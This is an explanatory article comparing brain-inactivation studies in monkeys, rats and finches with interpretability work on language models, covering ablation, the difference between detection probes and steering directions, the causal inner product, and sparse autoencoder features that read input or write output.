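The drug did work in LIP. Electrodes showed that the neurons had stopped firing. In a task where the monkeys were free to choose either of two remembered targets, they chose the target on the side opposite the silenced neurons 8.9% less often. Katz and colleagues suggested that LIP's decision signals may be feedback from decisions made elsewhere.

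Signals of this kind exist in the visual system. In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026) recorded local field potentials in MT and another visual area. These voltage fluctuations reflect a region's inputs as well as its own firing. Fluctuations at 30 to 70 hertz and at 70 to 150 hertz both predicted choices weakly, with choice probabilities of 0.526 and 0.521. After muscimol stopped the local neurons from firing, the 70 to 150 hertz signal fell to chance (0.501), but the 30 to 70 hertz signal hardly changed (0.521). Because the local neurons were silent, the remaining signal must have come from input to the area.

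Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, reached a different conclusion about LIP. They mapped the relevant neurons in four monkeys and silenced about 1.5 times as much cortex as earlier studies had. Two monkeys judged which way dots were moving, and two judged which of two flashed targets had appeared first. In the first 100 trials after silencing, all four chose the target on the side opposite the silenced cortex less often. In most sessions this bias shrank over a few hundred trials and had almost disappeared by trial 500, although the neurons were still silent. The bias was also weaker in later sessions for the three monkeys that received muscimol.

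At the end of the experiment, two of the monkeys still strongly preferred treats on the unaffected side, so they had not simply recovered from the drug. Neurons outside the silenced tissue had apparently compensated in the trained task but not in everyday behaviour. Jeurissen and colleagues do not know whether these were in the rest of LIP, LIP in the other hemisphere or another region.

A short-lived effect is easy to miss in an average. If a bias falls steadily to zero over the first 500 trials of a 1,500-trial session, the session average is only a sixth of the initial bias. Katz and colleagues looked for changes within and across sessions but found none. They also placed both targets on the same side, to limit compensation by the other hemisphere, and silencing still had no clear effect. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that the smaller injections in the earlier study probably left many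 relevant neurons working, so the effect may have been weaker and the compensation faster. They add that its motion display may have given monkeys less reason to accumulate evidence over time.

The two sets of results are compatible if LIP normally contributes to these decisions but monkeys can manage without much of it. Silencing an area may have no effect because the area does not contribute, because something else makes up for its loss, or because the silencing was incomplete. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on auditory cortex, notes that a spared part of an area can be enough to support some behaviours.

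### Compensation within a single trial

MT is a useful check because its role in judging motion is well established. Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018), in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, used weak red light to suppress small clusters of MT neurons with similar preferred directions. The monkeys then chose that direction less often, as though the experimenters had removed some of the motion. In the ten longest sessions, the effect was equivalent to 3.5 percentage points of motion coherence early in the session and 0.7 points later, which was not statistically significant. The effect shrank even though the light still suppressed the neurons, reducing firing by 28% in the early trials and by 40% in the later ones.

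The effect also depended on how long the dots were visible. In the first 500 trials of each session, it was 4.7 points when the dots and the light lasted less than about 350 milliseconds, but only 0.6 points when they lasted longer. The early part of the response was equally suppressed on short and long trials. Because the durations came in random order, the monkey could not have known in advance which trials would be long, so the compensation must have started within a few tenths of a second of the suppression.

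Learning from rewards probably doesn't explain the slower fading, because the monkeys earned about 4% more rewards on trials with the light than on trials without it. Fetsch and colleagues propose that downstream circuits detect that the suppressed activity is abnormal and rely on other neurons instead. In the linear model, silencing a cluster would then change the read-out weights as well as the firing rate. The effects of electrical stimulation, measured earlier in one of the same monkeys, did not fade during a session. Stimulation and silencing differ in more than whether they raise or lower activity, so it is unclear why only the effect of stimulation lasted.

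An experimenter who looked only at late trials or long stimuli would have concluded that these MT neurons play no part in judging motion.

### When silencing disturbs other regions

The opposite error is also possible, because temporarily silencing a brain area can disrupt a skill that survives the area's permanent loss. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Rats that have learned this can still do it after losing motor cortex. But temporarily silencing motor cortex with a small injection of muscimol severely disrupted the movement, and so did stimulation too weak to move the paw at rest. The researchers later destroyed motor cortex in one of the injected rats, and ten days afterwards it performed normally.

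They traced the cause in zebra finches. An area called Nif sends excitatory input to HVC, a region the bird needs to produce its learned song. Silencing Nif on both sides made adult birds produce something like the unstructured babbling of young ones. Birds whose Nif had been destroyed sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days later. Recordings from four birds with Nif destroyed on one side showed that HVC became much quieter immediately after the loss. Its activity during song was also abnormal, but returned to its earlier pattern within about three days.

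Otchy and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation that treated HVC as a chain of neurons, each setting off the next. Without input from Nif, many neurons failed to reach their firing threshold and the chain stopped early. When the simulation gradually lowered the neurons' thresholds to restore their usual firing rates, the whole chain ran again. Otchy and colleagues call an area such as Nif *permissive* for song, because song depends on its activity in the short term but not on any information it supplies. An *instructive* area contributes information or computation that the rest of the system lacks.

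The effects of silencing LIP and Nif faded, and there are two possible explanations for this. Other circuits may have taken over the area's function, or the area may never have had that function and its sudden loss may have disrupted circuits that later recovered. The form of the deficit helps to distinguish the two. Silencing LIP in one hemisphere biased monkeys against targets on the opposite side, as expected if that hemisphere normally contributes to the choice, but silencing Nif disrupted the whole song. The finches also recovered their individual songs without practice, which suggests that the songs were stored elsewhere. In MT, Katz and colleagues restored normal performance within the same session by moving the dots out of the part of the visual field covered by the silenced neurons, so the deficit there was not a general disturbance.

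### What interpretability can take from neuroscience

Neuroscientists and model researchers already share some methods. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes linear probes as essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, an established way to decode brain scans. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), Hu, Jiang and colleagues argue that model researchers should also adopt neuroscience's standards for drawing conclusions.

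Their argument is partly historical. Neuroscientists once explained how the brain represents objects by pointing to single cells that respond to faces. They later had to ask how populations of cells share the information, whether other regions use it and what each region computes. Researchers studying image-recognition networks repeated much of this history. They found units that detect particular objects, then learned that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance for the task.

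Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish several claims that each need their own evidence. Even a test showing that later processing uses some information does not establish what computation a component performs. For example, silencing LIP and silencing the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that helps control eye movements, both change choices, but they seem to affect different parts of the decision. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports that silencing the colliculus raised the evidence needed to choose one of the targets by about 32% in a fitted model.

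Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues tested how the two hemispheres depend on each other in a frontal area of the mouse brain, where activity predicts an upcoming movement. When they briefly silenced one hemisphere, this activity quickly returned to normal. When they silenced both, it did not recover before the mouse had to respond. Either side could evidently maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Similarly, the earlier toy model takes the median of three copies, so changing one copy does not alter its output but changing two together does. So when ablating one component has no effect, it is worth ablating its likely substitutes along with it. Testing every combination is rarely possible, as a dictionary of 16,384 features contains about 134 million pairs.

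Hu and colleagues offer a framework but do not test whether following it leads to better explanations or better steering. Their argument for adopting it is that neuroscientists have made the same errors before. That is a good reason to check for those errors in models, but it gives little evidence of how common they are.

### Where the comparison is weak

A language model's weights stay fixed while it runs. If an experimenter ablates a direction on 500 separate prompts, each run starts afresh, so the model cannot adapt over the series as the monkeys did. Within a run, later attention heads can still partly make up for ablated ones. Hu and colleagues present this as a parallel to the finches, but the finches' neurons needed hours or days to adjust, while a model's later layers respond at once, using the weights they already have. Training the model further after the ablation would be closer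 to the finches' recovery.

Compensation can also build up during an answer, because the model reads what it has already written. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards irrelevant topics. Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B interrupted itself and gave a better answer in 3.8% of responses while the steering continued. The rate was below 1% in four smaller models.

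Experiments on models are also far easier to control. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who studies artificial networks, points out that researchers can record every neuron without noise, read every connection weight, edit components and share the identical network with colleagues. Much of the dispute over LIP is about how far the drug spread, whereas an experimenter working on a model can set a chosen part of an activation to an exact value. Otchy and colleagues had to implant electrodes to see how silencing Nif disturbed HVC, but researchers can compare all of a model's later layers with and without a change. They still have to work out whether the change removed information that a later layer uses or disrupted that layer by giving it an unfamiliar input.

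Gradients have no counterpart in animal experiments. Neuroscientists infer read-out weights by stimulating or silencing one site after another, while one backward pass through a model gives all the sensitivities. But gradients can miss redundant information, as in the median example, where the gradient for each copy is zero.

Brains and transformers also differ in how later stages of processing can affect earlier ones. A decision signal in visual cortex may be feedback from a region where the choice has already been made. While a transformer is computing one token, its later layers cannot affect earlier ones, so a decision that a probe detects at layer 10 cannot have come from layer 20. But once the model has written a token, that token can affect every layer as the model computes the next ones. A probe applied later in the answer may therefore detect a decision that the model has already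 stated.

The cortex groups neurons with similar preferences, so a drug or an electrode can change one kind of signal more than others. The residual stream of a language model has no equivalent grouping. A direction in it usually involves many of the numbers in an activation, and the same numbers also help represent other concepts. Researchers must choose a direction before they can remove anything, and a null result may only mean they chose the wrong one.

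The animals had also practised one narrow task for months, which may have shaped which neurons they relied on. A language model learns from many kinds of text, and its later layers may use the same direction differently depending on the prompt. The proportion of brain sites where silencing had an effect therefore cannot be used to estimate the proportion of directions in a model that will change its behaviour when altered.

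## Why the best direction for detecting a concept is seldom the best for steering

A researcher with labelled examples of a concept can steer along the weights of a trained probe or along the difference between the mean activations of examples with and without the concept. Steering methods often reuse the probe. The two directions would be the same if the coordinates of an activation varied independently and by equal amounts, but in real activations the coordinates are correlated. A probe uses these correlations, which makes it a better detector than the mean difference but usually a worse steering direction.

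### Using an uninformative coordinate to cancel noise

Let $\Delta\mu$ be the mean difference. Let $\Sigma_W$ be the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much the coordinates vary, separately and together, among examples with the same label. A detector $w$ gives an activation the score $w^\top h$. Its *separation* is the gap between the average scores of the two classes, in standard deviations of the score within a class:

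$$d(w) = \frac{w^\top \Delta\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma_W\, w}}$$

To find the best detector, substitute $u = \Sigma_W^{1/2} w$. The separation becomes $u^\top \Sigma_W^{-1/2}\Delta\mu / \lVert u \rVert$, which is largest when $u$ points along $\Sigma_W^{-1/2}\Delta\mu$. Hence

$$w^* \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu, \qquad d(w^*) = \sqrt{\Delta\mu^\top \Sigma_W^{-1} \Delta\mu}.$$

Statisticians call $w^*$ the Fisher discriminant. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no score has a higher AUROC than the projection onto $w^*$, and a probe trained by logistic regression approaches the direction of $w^*$ as the number of examples grows.

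Suppose an activation has only two coordinates, $h_1$ and $h_2$. The concept raises the average of $h_1$ by 1 and leaves the average of $h_2$ unchanged, so $\Delta\mu = (1, 0)$. Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. On its own, $h_2$ is useless for detection, but when it is high, noise has probably raised $h_1$ too, so a detector can improve by subtracting a multiple of $h_2$ from $h_1$. The average of $h_1 - 0.8h_2$ still differs by 1 between the classes, while its standard deviation within each class falls from 1 to $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$. The separation between the classes therefore rises from 1 to 1.67 standard deviations.

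Scaled to unit length, this detector is $(0.78, -0.62)$. Steering along it with strength $\alpha$ raises the first coordinate by $0.78\alpha$ and lowers the second by $0.62\alpha$. The negative weight cancels noise during detection, but during steering it changes a coordinate unrelated to the concept.

| | Mean difference $(1, 0)$ | Best detector $(0.78, -0.62)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | 1 | 1.67 |
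| AUROC, with normal noise | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Change in the detector's own score | $0.78\alpha$ | $\alpha$ |
| Change in behaviour if it depends on $h_1$ | $\alpha$ | $0.78\alpha$ |
| ... if it depends on $h_1 - 0.8h_2$ | $\alpha$ | $1.28\alpha$ |
| ... if it depends on $h_1 + 2h_2$ | $\alpha$ | $-0.47\alpha$ |

Steering along the detector's direction raises the detector's own score fastest, so a researcher who used that score to check whether steering had worked would favour this direction however the model behaved. The effect on behaviour depends on how later layers use the activations, which neither direction takes into account unless the researcher restricts the detector to directions that influence those layers. Steering along the detector has the larger effect if later layers cancel noise as the detector does, but it moves the behaviour the wrong way if the behaviour depends heavily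 on the second coordinate. This may be one reason why some directions reported in earlier work detect a concept well but steer the opposite way.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met the same problem when they tried to locate brain processes from the weights of decoders. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues warned that a decoder can give significant weight to a recording channel whose activity is statistically independent of the process under study. This matters for some purposes but not others. They point out that a surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where a function originates, while a brain–computer interface for a paralysed patient only has to read the signal well.

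A *filter* is a set of weights that extracts a signal from the data. A *pattern* describes how the data change when the signal changes. To turn a filter $w$ into a pattern $a$, Haufe and colleagues multiply it by the covariance of all the data, $\Sigma_h$, which includes the difference between the classes:

$$a \propto \Sigma_h w, \qquad \Sigma_h = \Sigma_W + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu\,\Delta\mu^\top,$$

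where $\pi$ is the share of examples with the concept. Putting in the best detector gives

$$\Sigma_h \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu = \Delta\mu + \pi(1-\pi)\, d(w^*)^2\, \Delta\mu,$$

a multiple of the mean difference. In the two-coordinate example with equal classes, the filter $(1, -0.8)$ becomes $(0.61, 0)$, and the weight on the second coordinate disappears. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies this correction to magnetic recordings of brain activity because raw weights often fall on sources that have no relevant signal and only help to cancel correlated noise.

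The correction does not add information about the concept. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) points out that the filter affects the recovered pattern only through its predictions. If the true labels replace those predictions, the same calculation gives the mean difference without the need to train a probe. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016) cautions that patterns recovered from a poor decoder are unreliable, so using a probe can also make the result worse.

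Filters and patterns also differ when ablated. In the two-coordinate example, removing the detector's direction still lets a new detector reach an AUROC of 0.63, because some of the difference between the classes remains. Removing the mean difference leaves only the second coordinate, so detection falls to chance. In trained networks, projecting a concept out does not always erase it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an image model this can leave information in the covariance, which a detector can still recover using squares and products of the coordinates.

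### The causal inner product

Besides noise, overlap between concept directions can make a detector point away from the concept it detects. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives the example of a model that represents "cat" and "happy" along directions that are not perpendicular. To ignore happiness, the cat probe has to be perpendicular to the happy direction, so it cannot point along the cat direction.

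As an invented example, suppose a model represents "cat" along $(1, 0)$ and "happy" along $(0.6, 0.8)$. The probes that recover the two exactly are $(1, -0.75)$ and $(0, 1.25)$. Adding the cat direction raises the cat reading by 1 and doesn't change the happy reading. Adding the cat probe, scaled to unit length, raises the cat reading by 1.25 but also lowers the happy reading by 0.75. So even if later layers use exactly this probe to detect "cat", steering along it has a side effect as well as a larger effect on the cat reading.

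Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out how the two kinds of vector are related at the end of a model. There, the logit of each word is the product of the last activation and that word's row $\gamma$ of the output matrix. The difference $\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})$ measures how strongly an activation favours the female word. If other male–female pairs differ along the same direction, call it $r_c$, the reading vector of the concept $c$. A steering vector $s_c$ should change this concept and no other that can vary independently of it, such as capitalisation or language:

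$$s_c^\top r_c > 0, \qquad s_c^\top r_k = 0 \ \text{ for every such concept } k.$$

Ordinary angles between vectors cannot identify $s_c$, because training does not determine those angles. Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix $A$, and every final-layer activation by the inverse transpose of $A$, leaves all the model's probabilities the same but can change the angles between concepts. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes a broader version of this argument, treating the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses, each with a different rule for when two representations are equivalent.

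Park and colleagues instead define a *causal inner product*, under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. To estimate it, they assume that such concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. Knowing that a random word is French, for example, gives little information about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The simplest choice that fits this assumption turns reading vectors into steering vectors by

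$$s_c = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} r_c.$$

Haufe and colleagues' formula also converts a detector into a direction of change, but it uses the covariance of the activations, whereas the formula here uses the inverse covariance of the word vectors used to read the activations.

In a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, Park and colleagues added the male-to-female steering vector to the activation for "Long live the". This moved "queen" from the fourth most likely next word to the first and pushed "king" out of the top five. The intervention raised the logit of "queen" relative to that of "king" but did not change the logit of "King" relative to that of "king", as the theory predicts.

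These steering results are better evidence for the method than Park and colleagues' other finding, that the directions for different concepts are nearly perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* shows that the same transformation also gives nearly perpendicular results for joy and sadness, for lists of random words and for the word vectors of an untrained model. The transformation pushes most vectors towards that arrangement, whether or not the model treats the concepts as independent. The method also requires pairs of single-token words that differ only in the concept, and it is unclear what those pairs would be for truthfulness or sycophancy.

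Keeping some logit differences constant does not keep probabilities constant either, because the softmax depends on every logit. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026), Park, Nief and colleagues therefore use a covariance that depends on what the model currently predicts. For a probe $\beta$, each small step $\Delta h$ solves

$$\mathrm{Cov}[\gamma \mid h]\,\Delta h = \varepsilon \beta,$$

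where the model's own probabilities weight the words. The path made of these steps, which they call *dual steering*, reaches a given probe score with the smallest KL divergence from the original output, provided that a minimum exists. When the model is nearly certain of the next word, the matrix is close to singular, so in practice they add a small multiple of the identity.

In Gemma-3-4B, given a sentence ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", adding a probe for third-person verbs moved a lot of probability to the unrelated word "to" before producing the intended result. Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Plain addition of a mean difference of activations often preserved the probabilities of unrelated words well, although it could still change their ranking.

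### From detector to mean difference in three models

At the last layer, the read-out is a known matrix. Most steering happens in middle layers, where the read-out includes all the processing that follows, so researchers have to compare directions by experiment. Earlier comparisons, including the benchmark AxBench, had found the mean difference to be a strong steering baseline, but they tested a few fixed directions. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, instead moved continuously from detector to mean difference:

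$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

As $\lambda$ grows, the covariance correction weakens and $w_\lambda$ approaches the mean difference. $\lambda$ must be positive when an activation has more coordinates than there are examples, because $\Sigma_W$ then has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker express $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per coordinate. In the two-coordinate example, $\tau$ is 1, and $\lambda = \tau$ gives the direction $(0.93, -0.37)$, whose separation of 1.39 lies between those of the two extremes.

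They tested 14 directions in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at a layer slightly before the middle of each model. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering raised the log-likelihood of a true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the start of a restaurant or shop review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and measured the log-odds of positive against negative words. A direction could score higher merely because it disturbs the model more, so they compared all directions at strengths that produced the same average KL divergence on 200 neutral sentences. This divergence was small, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats depending on the model and concept.

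Detection was best near $\lambda = \tau$, where the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98. At the mean difference, the AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering was best with $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, where the direction is nearer the mean difference, in all six combinations of model and concept. For truthfulness, steering with the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the mean difference.

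Their explanation starts from a simple assumption, that only the part of a push along $\Delta\mu$ affects the behaviour. If $a_\lambda$ is the strength that the side-effect budget allows for $w_\lambda$, and $a_{\Delta\mu}$ the strength it allows for the mean difference, the relative effect should be

$$\frac{S(w_\lambda)}{S(\Delta\mu)} \approx \frac{a_\lambda}{a_{\Delta\mu}}\cos(w_\lambda, \Delta\mu).$$

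Near the best detector, the cosine with the mean difference was 0.25 to 0.46, compared with 0.78 in the two-coordinate example, so most of the detector's length lay in other directions. Within the budget, the detector could be applied at only 1.3 to 1.5 times the strength, which was too little to make up for this. The formula correctly predicted where steering would work best in all six cases, and its curves correlated with the measured ones at 0.91 to 1.00. It underestimated the effect of intermediate directions on sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, where something other than the component along $\Delta\mu$ must also have steered the model.

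Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, using six directions to save computing time. They compared the range of directions that steered about equally well with the range that detected about equally well. The steering range lay nearer the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, and in 55 of these the two ranges did not overlap. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference did not steer the model towards the truth. The pattern also held when they rotated activations towards a direction instead of adding it, in the four cases where they could make this comparison.

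In Gemma, the mean-difference direction steered both truthfulness and sentiment but hardly detected them, with AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.63. Screening out directions with poor detection scores would have discarded it.

### When an intermediate direction steers best

Directions nearer the mean difference tend to steer better, but the mean difference itself may not be the best. For sentiment, an intermediate direction chosen using one set of reviews had 27% to 56% more effect than the mean difference when tested on another set. But in these tests the detector was given up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the added phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker estimated the directions from the steering prompts themselves, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in two of the three models.

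The table gives steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect. "Different" and "matched" describe the texts used for detection and steering.

| Concept and model | $\lambda = \tau$, different | $\lambda = \tau$, matched | Best intermediate, different | Best intermediate, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
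| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

The direction at $\lambda = \tau$ also steered sentiment much less effectively when the texts were matched. With unmatched texts, the best sentiment detector had seemed to steer about as well as the mean difference. The matched sentiment texts were also shorter, so matching alone may not explain the change.

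The result for truthfulness in Gemma was the opposite. With matched texts, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ beat the mean difference by 30%, and the best intermediate direction beat it by 87%. This was mostly because the mean difference's effect fell, from 0.56 to 0.19 nats, after Sadeghi and Becker dropped an instruction from the steering prompt for the matched test.

The gain also depended on the layer. For truthfulness, an intermediate direction was clearly better than the mean difference at layers 16 and 18 of LLaMA, but not at layer 14, which was used in the main test. A value of $\lambda$ that works in one setting may not work in another, so anyone choosing a steering direction would do well to try several values at the layer and on the prompts where they intend to steer.

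### Moving a direction to another model

A probe and a steering vector also need different formulas when researchers transfer them between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map $M_{A\to B}$ from model A's activations to model B's on neutral text, and a separate map $M_{B\to A}$ back. A steering vector is a change in an activation, so it goes forward through the first map. A probe turns an activation into a score, so using A's probe in B means mapping B's activation back to A before scoring it:

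$$s_B = M_{A\to B}\, s_A, \qquad w_B = M_{B\to A}^\top\, w_A.$$

How well Gemma's mean differences steered the other models depended on the formula used to transfer them. They had 62% to 81% of the effect of those models' own mean differences when transferred with the formula for steering vectors, compared with −13% to 7% when transferred with the formula for probes.

With the right formula for each, transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's AUROC above chance, and transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the target's steering effect. The share kept was smaller for steering in 11 of 12 comparisons. This suggests that the models are more alike in how a concept can be detected than in how it can be changed, but the evidence is weak. AUROC has a ceiling, which makes losses look small, and when detection is measured by separation instead, the count falls to 9 of 12. The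 maps also fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text, which may explain part of the steering loss. By the criteria that Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive.

The sentiment directions transferred from LLaMA and Qwen to Gemma were roughly perpendicular to Gemma's own mean difference, with cosines of −0.17 and −0.02, yet they had about 70% of its effect. Gemma's mean difference probably has most of its length in directions unrelated to sentiment.

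### Confounds in the mean difference

The mean difference between two sets of examples contains everything that differs on average between them. If the true statements in a dataset are longer than the false ones, the direction for truth will include length. A probe has the same weakness. Park, Choe and Veitch note that a probe for French could also pick up gender if French texts were disproportionately about men.

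The mean difference can even steer worse than the detector. Suppose the two-coordinate example also has a third coordinate for text length, which is uncorrelated with the others, has variance 1, and averages 0.5 higher in examples with the concept because those texts are longer. Steering along the mean difference until the first coordinate has risen by 1 raises the length coordinate by 0.5. Steering along the detector to the same point raises it by only 0.18, but also lowers the second coordinate by 0.8. The detector gives length less weight because length separates the classes less well than the first two coordinates do together. An intermediate direction can change length less than the mean difference does and the second coordinate less than the detector does, which may be one reason such directions sometimes steer best.

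Holding the side effect fixed, as Sadeghi and Becker did, might not reveal a confound, because they measured it on the next token of neutral sentences, and a direction that changes length or tone may have most of its side effects in the answers. They also estimated and tested the truthfulness directions on different questions from the same dataset, TruthfulQA, so some of the steering effect may be specific to how that dataset words its true and false answers.

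The tests described here cover two concepts. For a third, whether the model can answer a question, steering with the detector and steering with the mean difference had more similar effects. All the detectors were computed with the covariance formula, and a probe trained on few examples can give a different direction. The truthfulness test measured the change in the relative likelihood of answers, which may be too small to change the answer the model gives.

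## Sparse autoencoder features that respond to input and features that drive output

Detecting a concept and steering it usually require different directions, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a separate vector for each. The value $z_i$ of feature $i$ depends on $r_i$, the feature's row of the matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, while steering adds a multiple of $d_i$, its column of $W_{\text{out}}$, to the model's activations. Researchers usually label a feature by collecting the text on which $z_i$ is highest and asking a language model what the passages have in common. This label describes what $r_i$ detects. The effect of amplifying the feature depends on how later layers use $d_i$, so even a clearly labelled feature may have no effect, or a different one from what its label suggests.

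### Reading a feature's role from its weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe features without using any text. They compare $r_i$ with the vector $e_t$ that represents token $t$ at the model's input, and $d_i$ with the row $u_t$ of the output matrix that produces the token's logit. Leaving out normalisation, the two scores are

$$\text{read}_i(t) = r_i^\top e_t, \qquad \text{write}_i(t) = u_t^\top d_i.$$

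A high read score means that the token tends to activate the feature, and a high write score means that the feature directly raises the token's logit. Researchers call the write score calculation the *logit lens*. It ignores what later layers do with $d_i$.

Liu and Deng counted a feature as token-like if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, many features in the first layers were token-like on the read side, but almost none were after the first third of the model. On the write side, the share of token-like features rose from near zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. The exact shares depend on the cut-offs, but the pattern across layers changed little when Liu and Deng changed them.

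In Gemma 2, both shares were high in the first and last layers and lower in the middle. Gemma 2 uses the same vectors for input and output tokens, and each SAE feature's read and write vectors are closely aligned. The logit lens can therefore list "primary" for an early feature that detects "primary", even if amplifying the feature never makes the model write that word.

Liu and Deng checked the write scores by ablating token-like features in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They paired each with a feature that was not token-like but was active at the same position and had a write vector of matching length. In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing the token-like feature changed the logit of that feature's top token more than removing the other feature did. The median changes were 0.8 to 7.1 for the token-like features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. The weights evidently predict which token a token-like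 feature will affect. The other features may still have large effects that the test missed, because it measured only the token-like feature's top token.

### The input score and the output score

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measures this distinction with two scores. Both use $\ell$, the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for a feature.

For the *input score*, they take up to 100 sentences on which the feature is strongly active and find the token in each where its value peaks. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, the score is the fraction that also appear in $\ell$:

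$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the *output score*, they run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and raise the feature's value by ten times the largest feature value on that prompt. They then find the token in $\ell$ that the model ranks highest as the next token. If its rank is $r$, its probability is $p$ and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, they compute

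$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}.$$

The vocabulary is so large that the factor in brackets is close to 1 for any likely token. The output score is therefore roughly the probability of one of the feature's own tokens under strong steering.

A feature in layer 8 that responds to the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Arad and colleagues amplified it while the model continued "She saw a". At low strength it had no visible effect. At medium strength the model wrote about a teacher, and at high strength it repeated "school" over and over. The feature seems to represent that the current word is "primary", and later layers use it to predict the next word. Amplifying it makes the model continue as if it had just read "primary", but this is a poor way to make the model write about things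 that are primary.

A feature in layer 22 has the opposite profile, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. The logit lens lists forms of the word "hair" for it. At a suitable steering strength, the model continued the same prompt with "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess". At a higher strength, it only repeated "hair". The output score can identify a promising feature, but because it is measured at a single high strength, researchers still have to find the strength that gives readable text.

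Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in between scored low on both.

Few features scored high on both input and output, and those that did often promoted words that follow their top token rather than the token itself. Amplifying a feature for "contact" produced "lenses", and one for "long" produced "term". Arad and colleagues suggest that such features may be less suitable for steering despite their high output scores.

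Discarding features with low output scores improved steering. Without a filter, the generated texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's list. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.9 raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4, while discarding the same number at random made no significant difference. The result is partly circular, because the output score and this measure of success use the same list of tokens. AxBench provides a more independent test.

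### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared methods of detecting and steering 500 concepts at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. To measure detection, they used the AUROC on texts with and without the concept. To measure steering, they had a language model rate each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it was relevant to the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings $a$, $b$ and $c$:

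$$\frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c}$$

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 1.2. A zero on any rating makes the score zero, so an answer that mentions the concept constantly but ignores the question scores zero. For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 steering strengths on half of the instructions and measured the score on the other half.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
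|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature with the best detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Choosing the SAE feature that best detected a concept, instead of the one with the matching label, raised the detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. The mean difference steered more than twice as well as the probe, although both detected concepts equally well.

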